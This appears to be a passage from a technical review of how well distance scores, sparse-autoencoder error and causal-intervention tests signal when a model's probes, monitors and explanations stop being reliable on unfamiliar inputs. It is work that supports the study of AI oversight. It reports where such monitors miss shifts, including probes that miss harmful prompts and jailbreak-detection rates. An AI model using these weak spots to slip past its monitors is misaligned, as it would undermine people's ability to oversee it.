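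Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, observed dilution in a real network. They trained a classifier on 100 kinds of object and showed it images of ten other kinds. The unfamiliar images differed from familiar ones along the 120 directions with the most variance, but looked similar along the rest. Those remaining directions still contributed much of the total distance, and the AUROC for separating unfamiliar from familiar images was only 0.750.

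### What the remedies give up

Ren and colleagues' remedy is to subtract the distance from the overall mean:

relative score for class c = D²_c − D²_overall

Directions in which the classes do not differ add about the same amount to both distances, so their contributions cancel. The AUROC rose to 0.811. The gain was larger for text. When the language model BERT had to spot requests outside a known list, the AUROC rose from 0.755 to 0.920. After BERT was fine-tuned on the task, the AUROC was about 0.98 with or without the remedy, so the remedy seems to matter mainly for models not trained on the classes in question, as is usually the case for a language model being probed.

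The cancellation also removes some real warnings. At (2, 30) in the two-cluster example, D² is 3,600 measured from the nearest class mean and 3,600.9 measured from the overall mean. The difference is −0.9, the same as for a typical dangerous chat at (2, 0), so the relative score would treat one of the most unusual activations in the table as ordinary.

Another option is to use fewer directions. Archimbaud and colleagues point out that someone who knows the directions in which outliers differ can avoid dilution by projecting the data onto them, but a company usually doesn't know in advance what will change. Keeping the directions with the most variance would have worked for Ren and colleagues' images, but the remaining directions worked better for Kamoi and Kobayashi's house numbers. The top nine of 512 components gave an AUROC of 0.881, and the other 503 gave 0.941, slightly better than using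 all 512. Those nine alone supported 94.1% accuracy at classifying familiar images, compared with 20.5% for the other 503, so the directions with nearly all the information for the task were less useful for the warning. A plausible reason for the different results is that house numbers look very different from everyday objects, whereas Ren and colleagues' unfamiliar images were of other everyday objects.

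Estimating Σ is also difficult, because for activations with 3,584 coordinates it has over six million distinct entries. Suppose the company fits Σ to 5,000 chats. If the activations are Gaussian, D² will average about 3,584 for those chats but about 12,700 for new chats of the same kind, because the fitted Σ understates the variance in many directions. A threshold based on the 5,000 chats would therefore flag nearly every ordinary new chat, so the threshold should be based on chats that weren't used to fit Σ.

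Σ has no inverse when there are fewer chats than coordinates. *Igeood* (2022) describes a common workaround, the pseudo-inverse, but this gives zero weight to any direction in which the stored chats did not vary. A new activation could move far in such a direction without changing D². Giving each class its own covariance makes the shortage of data worse. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) reports that this badly degraded the Mahalanobis score on a dataset with 100 classes, and attributes the drop to the small number of images in each class.

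Shrinkage stabilises the estimate by mixing Σ with a simpler matrix:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − α)Σ + αvI

where v is the average variance per coordinate, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) uses the Ledoit–Wolf method, which chooses α from the data. The cost is lower sensitivity in low-variance directions. In the first worked example, v is 2.125, and α = 0.1 would turn the variances from 4 and 0.25 into about 3.81 and 0.44. The distance of (0, 2) would then fall from 4 to 3.0, while that of (4, 0) would barely change. Shrinkage also does nothing about dilution, since every direction still contributes to the sum.

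A company can also combine distances from several layers. Lee and colleagues raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.939 to 0.984 this way. They weighted the layers by training a small classifier on validation examples. According to *Igeood*, these examples include both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the weights may suit the unfamiliar inputs that someone thought to collect. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* avoids this by converting each layer's distance into a p-value (the share of familiar inputs with a distance at least as large) and combining the p-values with a standard statistical test.

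*TrustMix* (Ziomek, Osborne and Teh, 2026) averages the distances equally across layers and also reports a better signal from intermediate layers than from the last layer alone. But if only one layer responds to a change, an equal average can again dilute that layer's signal. For a probe, a change at another layer can affect the output only through the layer the probe reads, so measuring distances at more layers may produce more warnings about changes that don't affect the probe's output.

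### Which directions to measure

In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) sort directions by their effect on a classifier's output instead of by variance. They apply a singular value decomposition to the weights of the classifier's last layer, which gives perpendicular directions ordered from most to least influential. They then split these directions into two groups so that, on average, an activation's components in the two groups have about the same length. The first group contains the decisive directions, and the second contains directions that the classifier barely uses.

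They scored new images by their similarity to the closest stored activations, using either part or the whole activation. For an image classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object, the AUROCs were:

| Part of the activation | Large shifts | Small shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Barely used directions | 0.927 | 0.675 |
| Whole activation | 0.878 | 0.718 |
| Decisive directions | 0.763 | 0.702 |

The barely used directions were clearly best for large shifts. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training pulls all activations, even those of unfamiliar images, towards the directions that represent known classes, and leaves the unused directions roughly as they were at random initialisation.

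For small shifts, distance in the decisive directions worked better than distance in the barely used ones, but not better than distance in the whole activation. The decisive directions became much more useful when Zöngür and colleagues used an energy score instead, under which an image counts as familiar if the classifier's outputs are large. They rescaled the decisive part of the activation, fed it to the last layer and calculated the score from the outputs, which reached 0.849 on small shifts. Their results therefore support using decisive directions for small shifts with a score based on outputs, but not with a distance.

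A direction that a model barely uses can still have high variance. When Zöngür and colleagues replaced their barely used directions with the low-variance principal components, the AUROC on large shifts dropped from 0.927 to 0.716. One direction in their classifier had no effect on the predicted probabilities but aligned most closely with the highest-variance component. Keeping only the low-variance components would have discarded much of that direction.

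A linear probe uses one direction, w, so the natural equivalent is to remove w from each activation and measure the distance in the remaining 3,583 dimensions. This should help detect large shifts, and it fits Doda's finding that the harmful prompts a probe missed differed from harmless ones mostly outside the directions the probe used. But Zöngür and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and their explanation doesn't obviously apply to probes, because a company fits a probe after the language model has been trained, so training has not moved the activations towards w. And since the probe ignores the other 3,583 dimensions, a large distance there is evidence that the input is unfamiliar, but by itself it is only weak evidence about whether the probe is wrong.

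The part about small shifts is even harder to apply. When only one direction decides the output, an energy score is roughly the probe's confidence, which is highest for activations like (8, 0). Wang and colleagues discuss an older score that measures what share of an activation's length lies in the directions a classifier uses. For a linear probe, this is the absolute cosine between h and w. In 3,584 dimensions, it will usually be close to zero for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

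### No detector wins throughout

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared 22 detection scores on image classifiers. They varied the architecture, the training method and the training data, and grouped unfamiliar datasets by how much their images differed from the familiar ones. For each combination, they looked for the scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one.

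| What the score had to detect | Convolutional networks | Fine-tuned vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's errors on familiar images | Scores based on predicted probabilities | Scores based on predicted probabilities |
| Small shifts | Scores based on the classifier's raw outputs | No consistent winner |
| Medium shifts | Similarity to class means, distance to decision boundaries, energy | Reconstruction error |
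| Large shifts | Similarity to class means or stored activations, distance to decision boundaries | Residuals and related scores |

None of the 22 scores was best in every comparison. The Mahalanobis score was rarely in the top group, even in a version that first scales activations to length 1. Scaling improved it in 93% of comparisons on one convolutional network and 61% on the transformers. On models trained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, the scaled version was best more often than any other score, but in only 34% of cases. Removing low-variance components improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks, but not enough to put it in a top group.

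Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict a shortlist of scores that would work for a new model from eight measurements of its last layer, such as how tightly each class clusters around its mean. This succeeded when they moved from one convolutional network to another. The performance gap between the best score on the shortlist and the best score available was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any single fixed choice. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, however, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. There is little reason to expect better results for probes on language models, so a company would have to compare scores on its own model and the changes it expects.

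The first row of the table may be the most relevant to oversight, because it covers errors rather than unfamiliarity. Scores based on probabilities ranked highest there, ahead of the distances. Distance still carries some information about errors on unfamiliar inputs. Ziomek and colleagues measured the rank correlation between Mahalanobis distance and the size of a model's error on nine tasks, using familiar and shifted data together. A correlation of 1 would mean that distance sorted the inputs perfectly by error. All nine correlations were positive, but they ranged from 0.08 to 0.49. The three language tasks used a model trained to predict Amazon review scores, and the correlations were 0.27 when the shifted data came from Tripadvisor, 0.22 for Google Play and 0.09 for Yelp.

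## Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders as a warning

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum of dictionary directions, which always leaves some reconstruction error. Measuring this error takes little compute and requires no labels. If a dictionary fitted to one kind of input reconstructs other kinds less accurately, the error could serve as a validity score.

### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

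An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which adds up dictionary directions in those proportions:

z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b)

ĥ = W_dec·z

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features are off for any one activation. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. There are usually many more features than coordinates; one public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 features for activations with 4,096 coordinates. Training minimises the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty on the total feature strength, which keeps the number of active features low.

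A user can read three numbers from the result:

- **Reconstruction error** is ‖h − ĥ‖².
- **The number of active features** is the count of non-zero entries in z. Some SAEs always keep the k strongest features, and for those the count cannot serve as a warning.
- **The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU)** is ‖h − ĥ‖²/‖h − μ‖², where μ is the mean training activation. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, and above 1 when μ would have been a better guess than ĥ. Over a whole dataset, researchers often report explained variance, which is 1 minus the FVU.

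For example, suppose the activations have two coordinates and a mean of (1, 1), and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, subtracts 0.5 and sets negative results to zero.

| Activation | Rebuilt as | Active features | Squared error | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (3.5, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
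| (1.5, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| (0, −4) | (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | 0.62 |
| (40, 0) | (39.5, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0002 |

The activation at (0, −4) has by far the largest error because no feature covers its direction. But its FVU is lower than that of (1.5, 1), an ordinary activation whose FVU is high only because it lies close to the mean. The activation at (0, −4) also has the fewest active features, so a rule that treats extra features as a warning would miss it. The activations at (4, 0) and (40, 0) have the same error because both lie along a dictionary direction, even though the second is ten times as long. Probes have a similar problem with activations far out along w.

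### The energy score

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine error and features in a single number that they call energy:

energy(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ·log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The error term divides the squared error by s, the median error on the SAE's training data, so it is about 1 for a typical training activation. The feature term adds up the strengths of the active features, giving more weight to rare ones. Here pᵢ is the share of training activations on which feature i is active. With natural logarithms, the weight is 6.9 for a feature active on one training activation in 1,000, 2.2 for one in ten, and 0 for one in two. A feature active on 90% of training activations has a weight of −2.2, so it lowers the energy.

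Suresh and colleagues controlled what counted as unfamiliar by training a small language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain almost no typos. They trained an SAE on the same stories, then added typos to new ones, at most one per word. The mean energy was 527.9 on clean text and 568.7 when half the words had typos. When only 20% of words had typos, the energies overlapped heavily with those of clean text. The number of different features active over a passage rose by nearly 30% when every word had a typo.

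The AUROCs for separating clean passages from passages with typos were:

| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy (how uncertain the model is) | 0.573 | 0.784 |

A threshold set two standard deviations above the mean energy of clean passages flagged 99.8% of passages with typos in 80% of their words, and 2.3% of clean passages.

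On the passages with typos in 20% of words, energy had an absolute correlation of less than 0.09 with both Mahalanobis distance and entropy. Suresh and colleagues take this as a sign that energy captures something different. With typos in 80% of words, however, its correlation was 0.66 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.43 with entropy, so energy is nearly uncorrelated with the other scores only when the shift is mild. Energy and Mahalanobis distance both carry information about mild shifts, so combining them might work better than using either alone.

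The SAE signal's name can be misleading, because energy probably has little to do with reconstruction error. Suresh and colleagues wanted the error and feature terms to be on a similar scale. But if the error term is about 1 for a typical activation, nearly all of the 527.9 must come from the feature term, unless a few errors are enormous. For the error term alone to explain the rise of 41 points, the average error would have to grow by about 40 times the median. So the typo results mostly show that unfamiliar text activates more of the rare features, or activates them more strongly.

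Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, detect unfamiliar images without using reconstruction error. They train SAEs on several layers of an image classifier and compare each new image's feature strengths with the average for the class that the classifier predicts. The score is the cosine similarity between the two, averaged over layers. On eight sets of unfamiliar images, its average AUROC was 0.924 for a vision transformer, compared with 0.894 for Mahalanobis distance. For an older convolutional network, its average was 0.896, only slightly above the best rival's 0.893. Some of the advantage comes from using several layers, which also improved detection by nearest-neighbour distance.

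These AUROCs all measure how well a score detects unfamiliar inputs. Suresh and colleagues came closer to measuring failure by using 9,938 jailbreak attempts against Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of which succeeded. Successful jailbreaks activated more features at the last token of the prompt. A detector that used only the number of extra features flagged 67% of the successful jailbreaks, but also 32% of the unsuccessful ones. They also found that typos in 5% of words cut Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active features grew as they added typos, but this doesn't show that Llama is more likely to get a question wrong when the question activates more features.

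### When the SAE and the model learned from different data

In the TinyStories experiment, the model and the SAE learned from the same text, so whatever was unusual for one was unusual for the other. Usually the two learn from different text. For Llama, Suresh and colleagues used an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on a large collection of chat logs, whereas Llama itself learned from a far larger and more varied corpus. If s and the pᵢ come from chat logs, a high energy means that an activation is unusual compared with Llama's activations on chats, even though Llama might have seen a lot of similar text in training.

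Llama's mean energy was 771.8 on clean TinyStories passages and 858.9 when 80% of the words had typos, and the two distributions overlapped more than the small model's. Suresh and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen many typos in training. But the SAE was trained on chats, where people make typos, so it had probably seen many too. Clean children's stories may also have been unfamiliar to the SAE, which would raise the energy on the clean passages. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

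For a company with a probe, the right standard of familiarity is the set of chats on which it measured the probe's accuracy, rather than the training data of the model or the SAE. The company could recompute s and every pᵢ on those chats with little compute, although the dictionary directions would still come from other data.

### The faithfulness gap

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, study why an SAE's explanations get worse on new data. Their answer is that the model's activations start to lie along directions other than the ones that dominate the dictionary. They measure the mismatch as follows:

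1. Collect a batch of new activations and compute M_OOD, the average of hhᵀ. This resembles a covariance matrix, but without subtracting the mean.
2. Find the r eigenvectors of M_OOD with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions along which the new activations are largest. Π_OOD is the projection onto them.
3. Find the r strongest directions in the decoder's weights. Π_dec is the projection onto those.
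4. Compute the faithfulness gap, Δ = ‖Π_OOD − Π_dec‖, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The gap is 0 if the two sets of directions span the same space, and at most √(2r).

Lim and colleagues prove a limit on how large the gap can get. Suppose the dictionary's strongest directions match those of the original activations, whose average of hhᵀ is M_ID. Then

Δ ≤ (2/γ_ID)·‖M_OOD − M_ID‖

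where γ_ID is the difference between the r-th and the next eigenvalue of M_ID. They also bound what the gap costs. Define the loss as the average squared length of the part of an activation that lies outside the r chosen directions, and the excess loss as the dictionary's loss minus the lowest loss that any r directions could achieve. Then

(γ_OOD/2)·Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2)·Δ²

Here λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_OOD, and γ_OOD is defined like γ_ID.

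In two dimensions with r = 1, suppose M_OOD has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and the dictionary's main direction is tilted by 30° from the activations' main direction. The gap is Δ = √2 × sin 30° = 0.71. The best single direction captures 9 of the total 10, leaving a loss of 1. The tilted direction captures 9 × cos² 30° + 1 × sin² 30° = 7, leaving a loss of 3, so the excess loss is 2. Both bounds also equal (8/2) × 0.5 = 2, because they coincide in two dimensions.

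The lower and upper limits on the excess loss can be far apart in higher dimensions. With eigenvalues of 9, 1.2 and 1, and r = 2, the excess loss could be anywhere between 0.1Δ² and 4Δ². The limit on the gap Δ can be even looser. If M_ID in the two-dimensional example also has eigenvalues 9 and 1, that limit is 1.41, which is already the largest value Δ can take. And if every activation doubled in length, M would quadruple while the gap stayed at zero.

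The gap describes a population of inputs, because M_OOD is an average. A single activation has only one direction, so it can't be used to estimate r directions. Lim and colleagues used about 2,048 activations each time. A company could compute the gap for last week's tool records and learn that explanations of them had probably become less reliable, but it wouldn't learn which explanations were affected. If 1% of the records were attacks, they would normally contribute only about 1% of M_OOD and barely affect the gap.

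The SAE may still be able to represent the new activations when the gap is large. A dictionary with more features than coordinates can usually span the whole space, but Δ uses only its r strongest directions.

### Repairing the dictionary

Lim and colleagues use the same batch of unlabelled activations to repair the dictionary. They rotate its main directions onto those of the new activations, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least. They then refit the decoder to the new activations, with penalties for moving far from the rotated version. The encoder stays the same, so each input still activates the same features with the same strengths. The repair took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small, 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B and about 30 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B.

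They tested faithfulness in two ways. Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's output score drops when they remove the 32 features that the explanation ranks as most important, so higher is better. They also replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured the change in cross-entropy, the model's prediction error, where closer to zero is better. For SAEs on HaluEval, a set of prompts that tend to induce hallucinations, the results were:

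| Model | Comprehensiveness, before → after repair | Change in cross-entropy, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.134 → 1.303 | 0.0406 → 0.0017 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.425 → 1.885 | 0.0252 → 0.0163 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.789 → 0.794 | 0.0652 → 0.0602 |

On the two small models, the repair usually did at least as well as spending up to four hours retraining the SAE on 100 million tokens of the new data. On Llama, the model closest in size to those people would want to oversee, comprehensiveness rose by less than 1%.

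One of Lim and colleagues' experiments, on a GPT-2 Small transcoder (a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input), counts against using the gap as a measure of faithfulness. Rotation alone cut the gap from 7.63 to 0, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting without rotation left the gap at 5.88 and raised comprehensiveness to 0.85. Doing both gave a gap of 1.59 and the best comprehensiveness, 0.96. The dictionary with no gap gave the least faithful explanations, probably because the rotated directions no longer suited the features the unchanged encoder activated.

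The repair can also change what a feature does. On a prompt for which the model predicts "American", the same three features had a combined effect on nationality words, relative to other words, of −0.55 with the old dictionary and +1.39 after the repair. Anyone who labelled those features by their effects would have to check the labels again.

### Switching off an intervention when the error is high

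Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, let reconstruction error decide whether to use an SAE at all, and judged the decision by its effect on accuracy. They worked with CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. Their method steers CLIP by amplifying an image's active SAE features and adding the resulting change to its activation. Apart from a final rescaling, the steered activation is

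h + α(h − b) + α(ĥ − h)

where α sets the strength and b is roughly the mean training activation. The middle term exaggerates what distinguishes the image from the average. The last term is reconstruction error, and the ratio of the middle term's length to its length is about 1/√FVU.

Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on images from three datasets. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures of everyday things, the FVU was about 0.21, which makes the ratio 2.2, and steering raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the FVU was 0.44 and steering raised accuracy by 3.1 points. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the FVU was 1.93, the ratio was 0.72, and steering lowered accuracy by 3.0 points. The high error was a correct warning that the SAE did not work well on the bird photographs. A test that looked only for new kinds of data could have missed the problem, because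 the bird photographs were part of the SAE's training data.

They then added a gate that turns steering off for any image whose FVU exceeds a threshold. In the table, the threshold is the 99th percentile of FVU on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images.

| Dataset | Accuracy without steering | Steering every image | With the gate | Images steered with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
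| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 7.0% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8% | 48.8% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Flower102 | 63.7% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 22.7% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 23.8% |
| Food101 | 80.7% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 0.9% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 85.5% |

The gate prevented the losses on aircraft, scenes and birds, mainly by turning steering off for nearly every image. It also removed most of the gain on Caltech101 and all of it on Food101. Flower102 was the only one of these datasets where steering only selected images worked noticeably better than steering all or none of them.

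On EuroSAT, the strictest gate, set at the 90th percentile, made things worse. It steered 54% of the images and reached 30.4%, which is below the accuracy both without steering and with steering everywhere. These figures imply that steering cost 1.2 points of overall accuracy on the images that the gate let through, and would have gained 0.4 points on those it held back. A low FVU therefore picked out the images on which steering did harm. (The Tiny-ImageNet figures can't all come from the same set-up. The loosest gate turned steering off for 0.7% of images, yet accuracy was 1.1 points lower than with no gate.)

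### Why low error cannot certify an explanation

Even on familiar data, an SAE can rebuild activations well from the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, then made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and counted a true feature as recovered if some dictionary direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

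When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 0.67 of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, recovered 99.9%. An explained variance of about 0.67 is a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of about 0.33, which falls between the values for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where Chatzoudis and colleagues' steering worked.

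In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. A user could not have used reconstruction error to decide which SAE to trust. The features the SAEs missed were mostly rare, which is a problem for oversight because dangerous behaviour is usually rare too.

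Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma 2 2B while keeping every dictionary direction close to its random starting point. One of these explained 0.79 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary SAE. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because "close" meant a cosine of at least 0.8, or an angle of up to 37°, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. When the directions were fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58. The test on artificial data is stronger evidence, although it used features that were independent of one another, which real features probably are not.

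High reconstruction error can warn that a sparse autoencoder is being used outside its validity range, even though low error doesn't prove that its dictionary is correct. A dictionary with the wrong directions can still fit its training activations better than other activations. For the same reason, the residual outside the main principal components works as a warning whether or not the components mean anything.

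### When the explanation uses only a few features

Reconstruction error covers the whole activation, but an explanation or a monitor typically relies on a few features. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied GPT-2 Small on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other. The model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. Munigety's SAE explained 99.7% of the variance in the activations, but the 15 features he had linked to particular names explained only 31%. Those 15 features could fail while the total error stayed small. The error could also rise because of a part of the activation that has nothing to do with names.

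Munigety then used the name features as monitors, each raising an alarm when its feature passed a threshold. The false alarm rate was 1% on the original type of sentence, 3% with new places and objects, and 4% with a new sentence structure. The monitors still caught every real case and their AUROC stayed at 1.00, so only the threshold was wrong, much as when Shire and Kim changed the model but kept the same probe. On a mixture of old and new sentences, a higher threshold gave 99% recall and a false alarm rate that rounded to zero.

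The geometry of SAE features is one reason to expect such false alarms. In an SAE that uses ReLU, a feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, and that region extends far beyond the training data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a set of features can match a concept exactly on the available data and still cover large regions that contain none of that data. New inputs may fall in those regions and activate the features without being examples of the concept.

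The new sentence structure also weakened the features as explanations, but this was not apparent from their activations, whose average strengths ranged from 27 to 44, compared with 28 to 52 on the original sentences. Removing a feature now reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.42 logits (the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities), down from 0.89. The features still indicated which name the model would choose, but they accounted for only about half as much of the choice as before. The study covers only one small model and one narrow task.

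## Finding the inputs on which a causal explanation holds

Researchers test causal explanations by changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on the output, as Munigety did when he removed features. This is more direct than measuring distance or reconstruction error, but it takes more computation.

A causal explanation specifies which intermediate values a network uses to reach its answer and where in the network each value sits. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes such an explanation as a small causal model, consisting of variables and rules for computing them, together with a translation between those variables and the network's activations. The explanation is exact if changing the network, running it and translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the change first and then running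 the small model with it.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, X + Y + Z, each from 1 to 10. One possible explanation is that the network first computes P = X + Y and later adds Z. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as 4 + 2 + 8. P should be 6, and the output is 14.
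2. Run it on a source input, such as 3 + 9 + 7, and save the part of the activation that supposedly holds P, which should now be 12.
3. Run the base input again, but replace its P with the saved one.
4. Compare the output with the explanation's prediction, 12 + 8 = 20.

An output of 14 would suggest that the replaced part has no effect, and 19 that it holds the source's complete sum. (Pîslar and colleagues give 19 as the prediction, but only because they add 3 and 9 to get 11.)

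This swap is an interchange intervention. A value like P usually occupies a few directions that cut across many coordinates, so researchers often train a set of directions to make the swaps work. If the rows of Q are those directions, at right angles and of length 1, the new activation is

h_new = h_base − QᵀQ·h_base + QᵀQ·h_source

For example, if Q selects the first of two coordinates, swapping from (−1, 7) into (2, 5) gives (−1, 5).

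Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the explanation's prediction. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the explanation's final output and ignores its variables, its rules and how they connect.

### What an average of 80% can hide

Suppose an explanation holds for nine of ten inputs, and every swap involving the tenth fails. The ten inputs form 45 pairs. All 36 pairs among the nine good inputs succeed, and the nine pairs that include the tenth fail, so the IIA is 36/45, or 80%.

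An explanation that is completely reliable on nine inputs in ten and useless on the tenth has about the same IIA as one that fails at random on one swap in five, but a user should treat the two very differently. In general, an explanation that fails on a share p of inputs has an IIA of about (1 − p)². If 1% of inputs are attacks and the explanation fails on every one of them, its IIA is still about 98%.

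In a real example from *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each letter is a comparison between two tokens that is true half the time. They found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of 78%, but concluded that it tracked only C.

A short calculation supports them. If the location held only C, the output after a swap would combine the base's "A and B" with the source's C. That output would differ from the source's full answer only when the source's C is false (probability 1/2) and "A and B" is true for exactly one of the two inputs (probability 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8). So 3/16 of swaps would fail, giving an IIA of 81%, close to the measured 78%.

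IIA also depends on how much the tester swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. The 99% therefore applies only to small swaps, but the 69% doesn't prove that the simplification is wrong about normal inputs, because large swaps may put a network into states that no real image would produce.

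### Simplified models that diverge on new inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that good agreement may not carry over to new data. They trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the second layer's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use.

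One simplified version of the network kept only four directions of the vectors that attention compares. On bracket patterns that had occurred in training, it made nearly the same predictions as the original network. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Someone who used the simplified version to forecast the original's behaviour would have expected errors that the original didn't make.

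Another simplification put all the attention on the highest-scoring token. The simplified version matched the original network on every test except sequences nested more deeply than those in training. On these, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version slightly more often. This kind of mistake is more dangerous for oversight because it makes the original network look more reliable than it is.

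Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger networks trained to complete Java code, simplifying one attention head (one of several parallel attention units in a layer) at a time. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that helps copy words from earlier in the code. When the network had to repeat a word, simplifying this head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. Not every change in the data had this effect, since agreement was not visibly lower on Java code with deeper nesting.

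They suggest that a simplification keeps the features that vary most in the data used to build it, but the network relies on weaker features for unusual inputs. The faithfulness gap in sparse autoencoders has a similar cause.

Researchers can also repeat the search for an explanation on new data and check whether they find the same parts of the model. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image classes and measures overlap as the number of parts found both times divided by the number found at least once. Leaving out parts whose role was unstable generally increased the overlap, but it still varied widely between classes on one set of anomalous images. This method needs enough new data to repeat the search, so it can't check a single input.

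### Dividing the inputs among several explanations

In the addition task, no single explanation described the middle layers well. Early layers held X, Y and Z separately, and the last held only the total, but between them each partial sum matched the network on some inputs and not others. Pîslar and colleagues therefore let different explanations apply to different inputs. They illustrate the idea by dividing the 1,000 possible inputs by the size of X:

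| Inputs | Explanation | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| X is 1 to 3 | Add X and Y, then Z | 300 |
| X is 4 to 6 | Add Y and Z, then X | 300 |
| X is 7 to 10 | Add all three at once | 400 |

The third explanation is always accurate because it makes no claim about intermediate steps. They define the strength of a combined explanation as the share of inputs that have a non-trivial explanation, which is 60% here.

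In their experiments, the swaps determine the division:

1. For each candidate explanation, swap between every pair of inputs in both directions, and score the pair 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. Rank the inputs by how many successful pairs they belong to, and add them one by one to a region while its average score stays above a chosen standard.
3. Give the largest region to the explanation that produced it, remove those inputs and repeat.
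4. Give any remaining inputs the trivial explanation.

A second task was to evaluate logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. At a standard of 100%, one combination of two explanations covered 88% of the inputs, while each explanation alone covered less than half. At a standard of 80%, single explanations covered every input, so a user who accepted an average of 80% would have had no reason to look for regions.

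The 88% coverage with two explanations doesn't show that the network switches between two methods, because the procedure selects inputs whose swaps succeed, and a second explanation gives it more chances to find such inputs. The resulting regions are also only lists of inputs, which is practical when there are 64 or 1,000 inputs but not for ordinary text.

### Extending a region to untested inputs

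Li and colleagues add a classifier that predicts whether a new input belongs to the region. They start with inputs that the model answers correctly and connect each pair for which the swap works in both directions. They then look for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finding the largest fully connected group is computationally intractable in general, so they use an approximate search.

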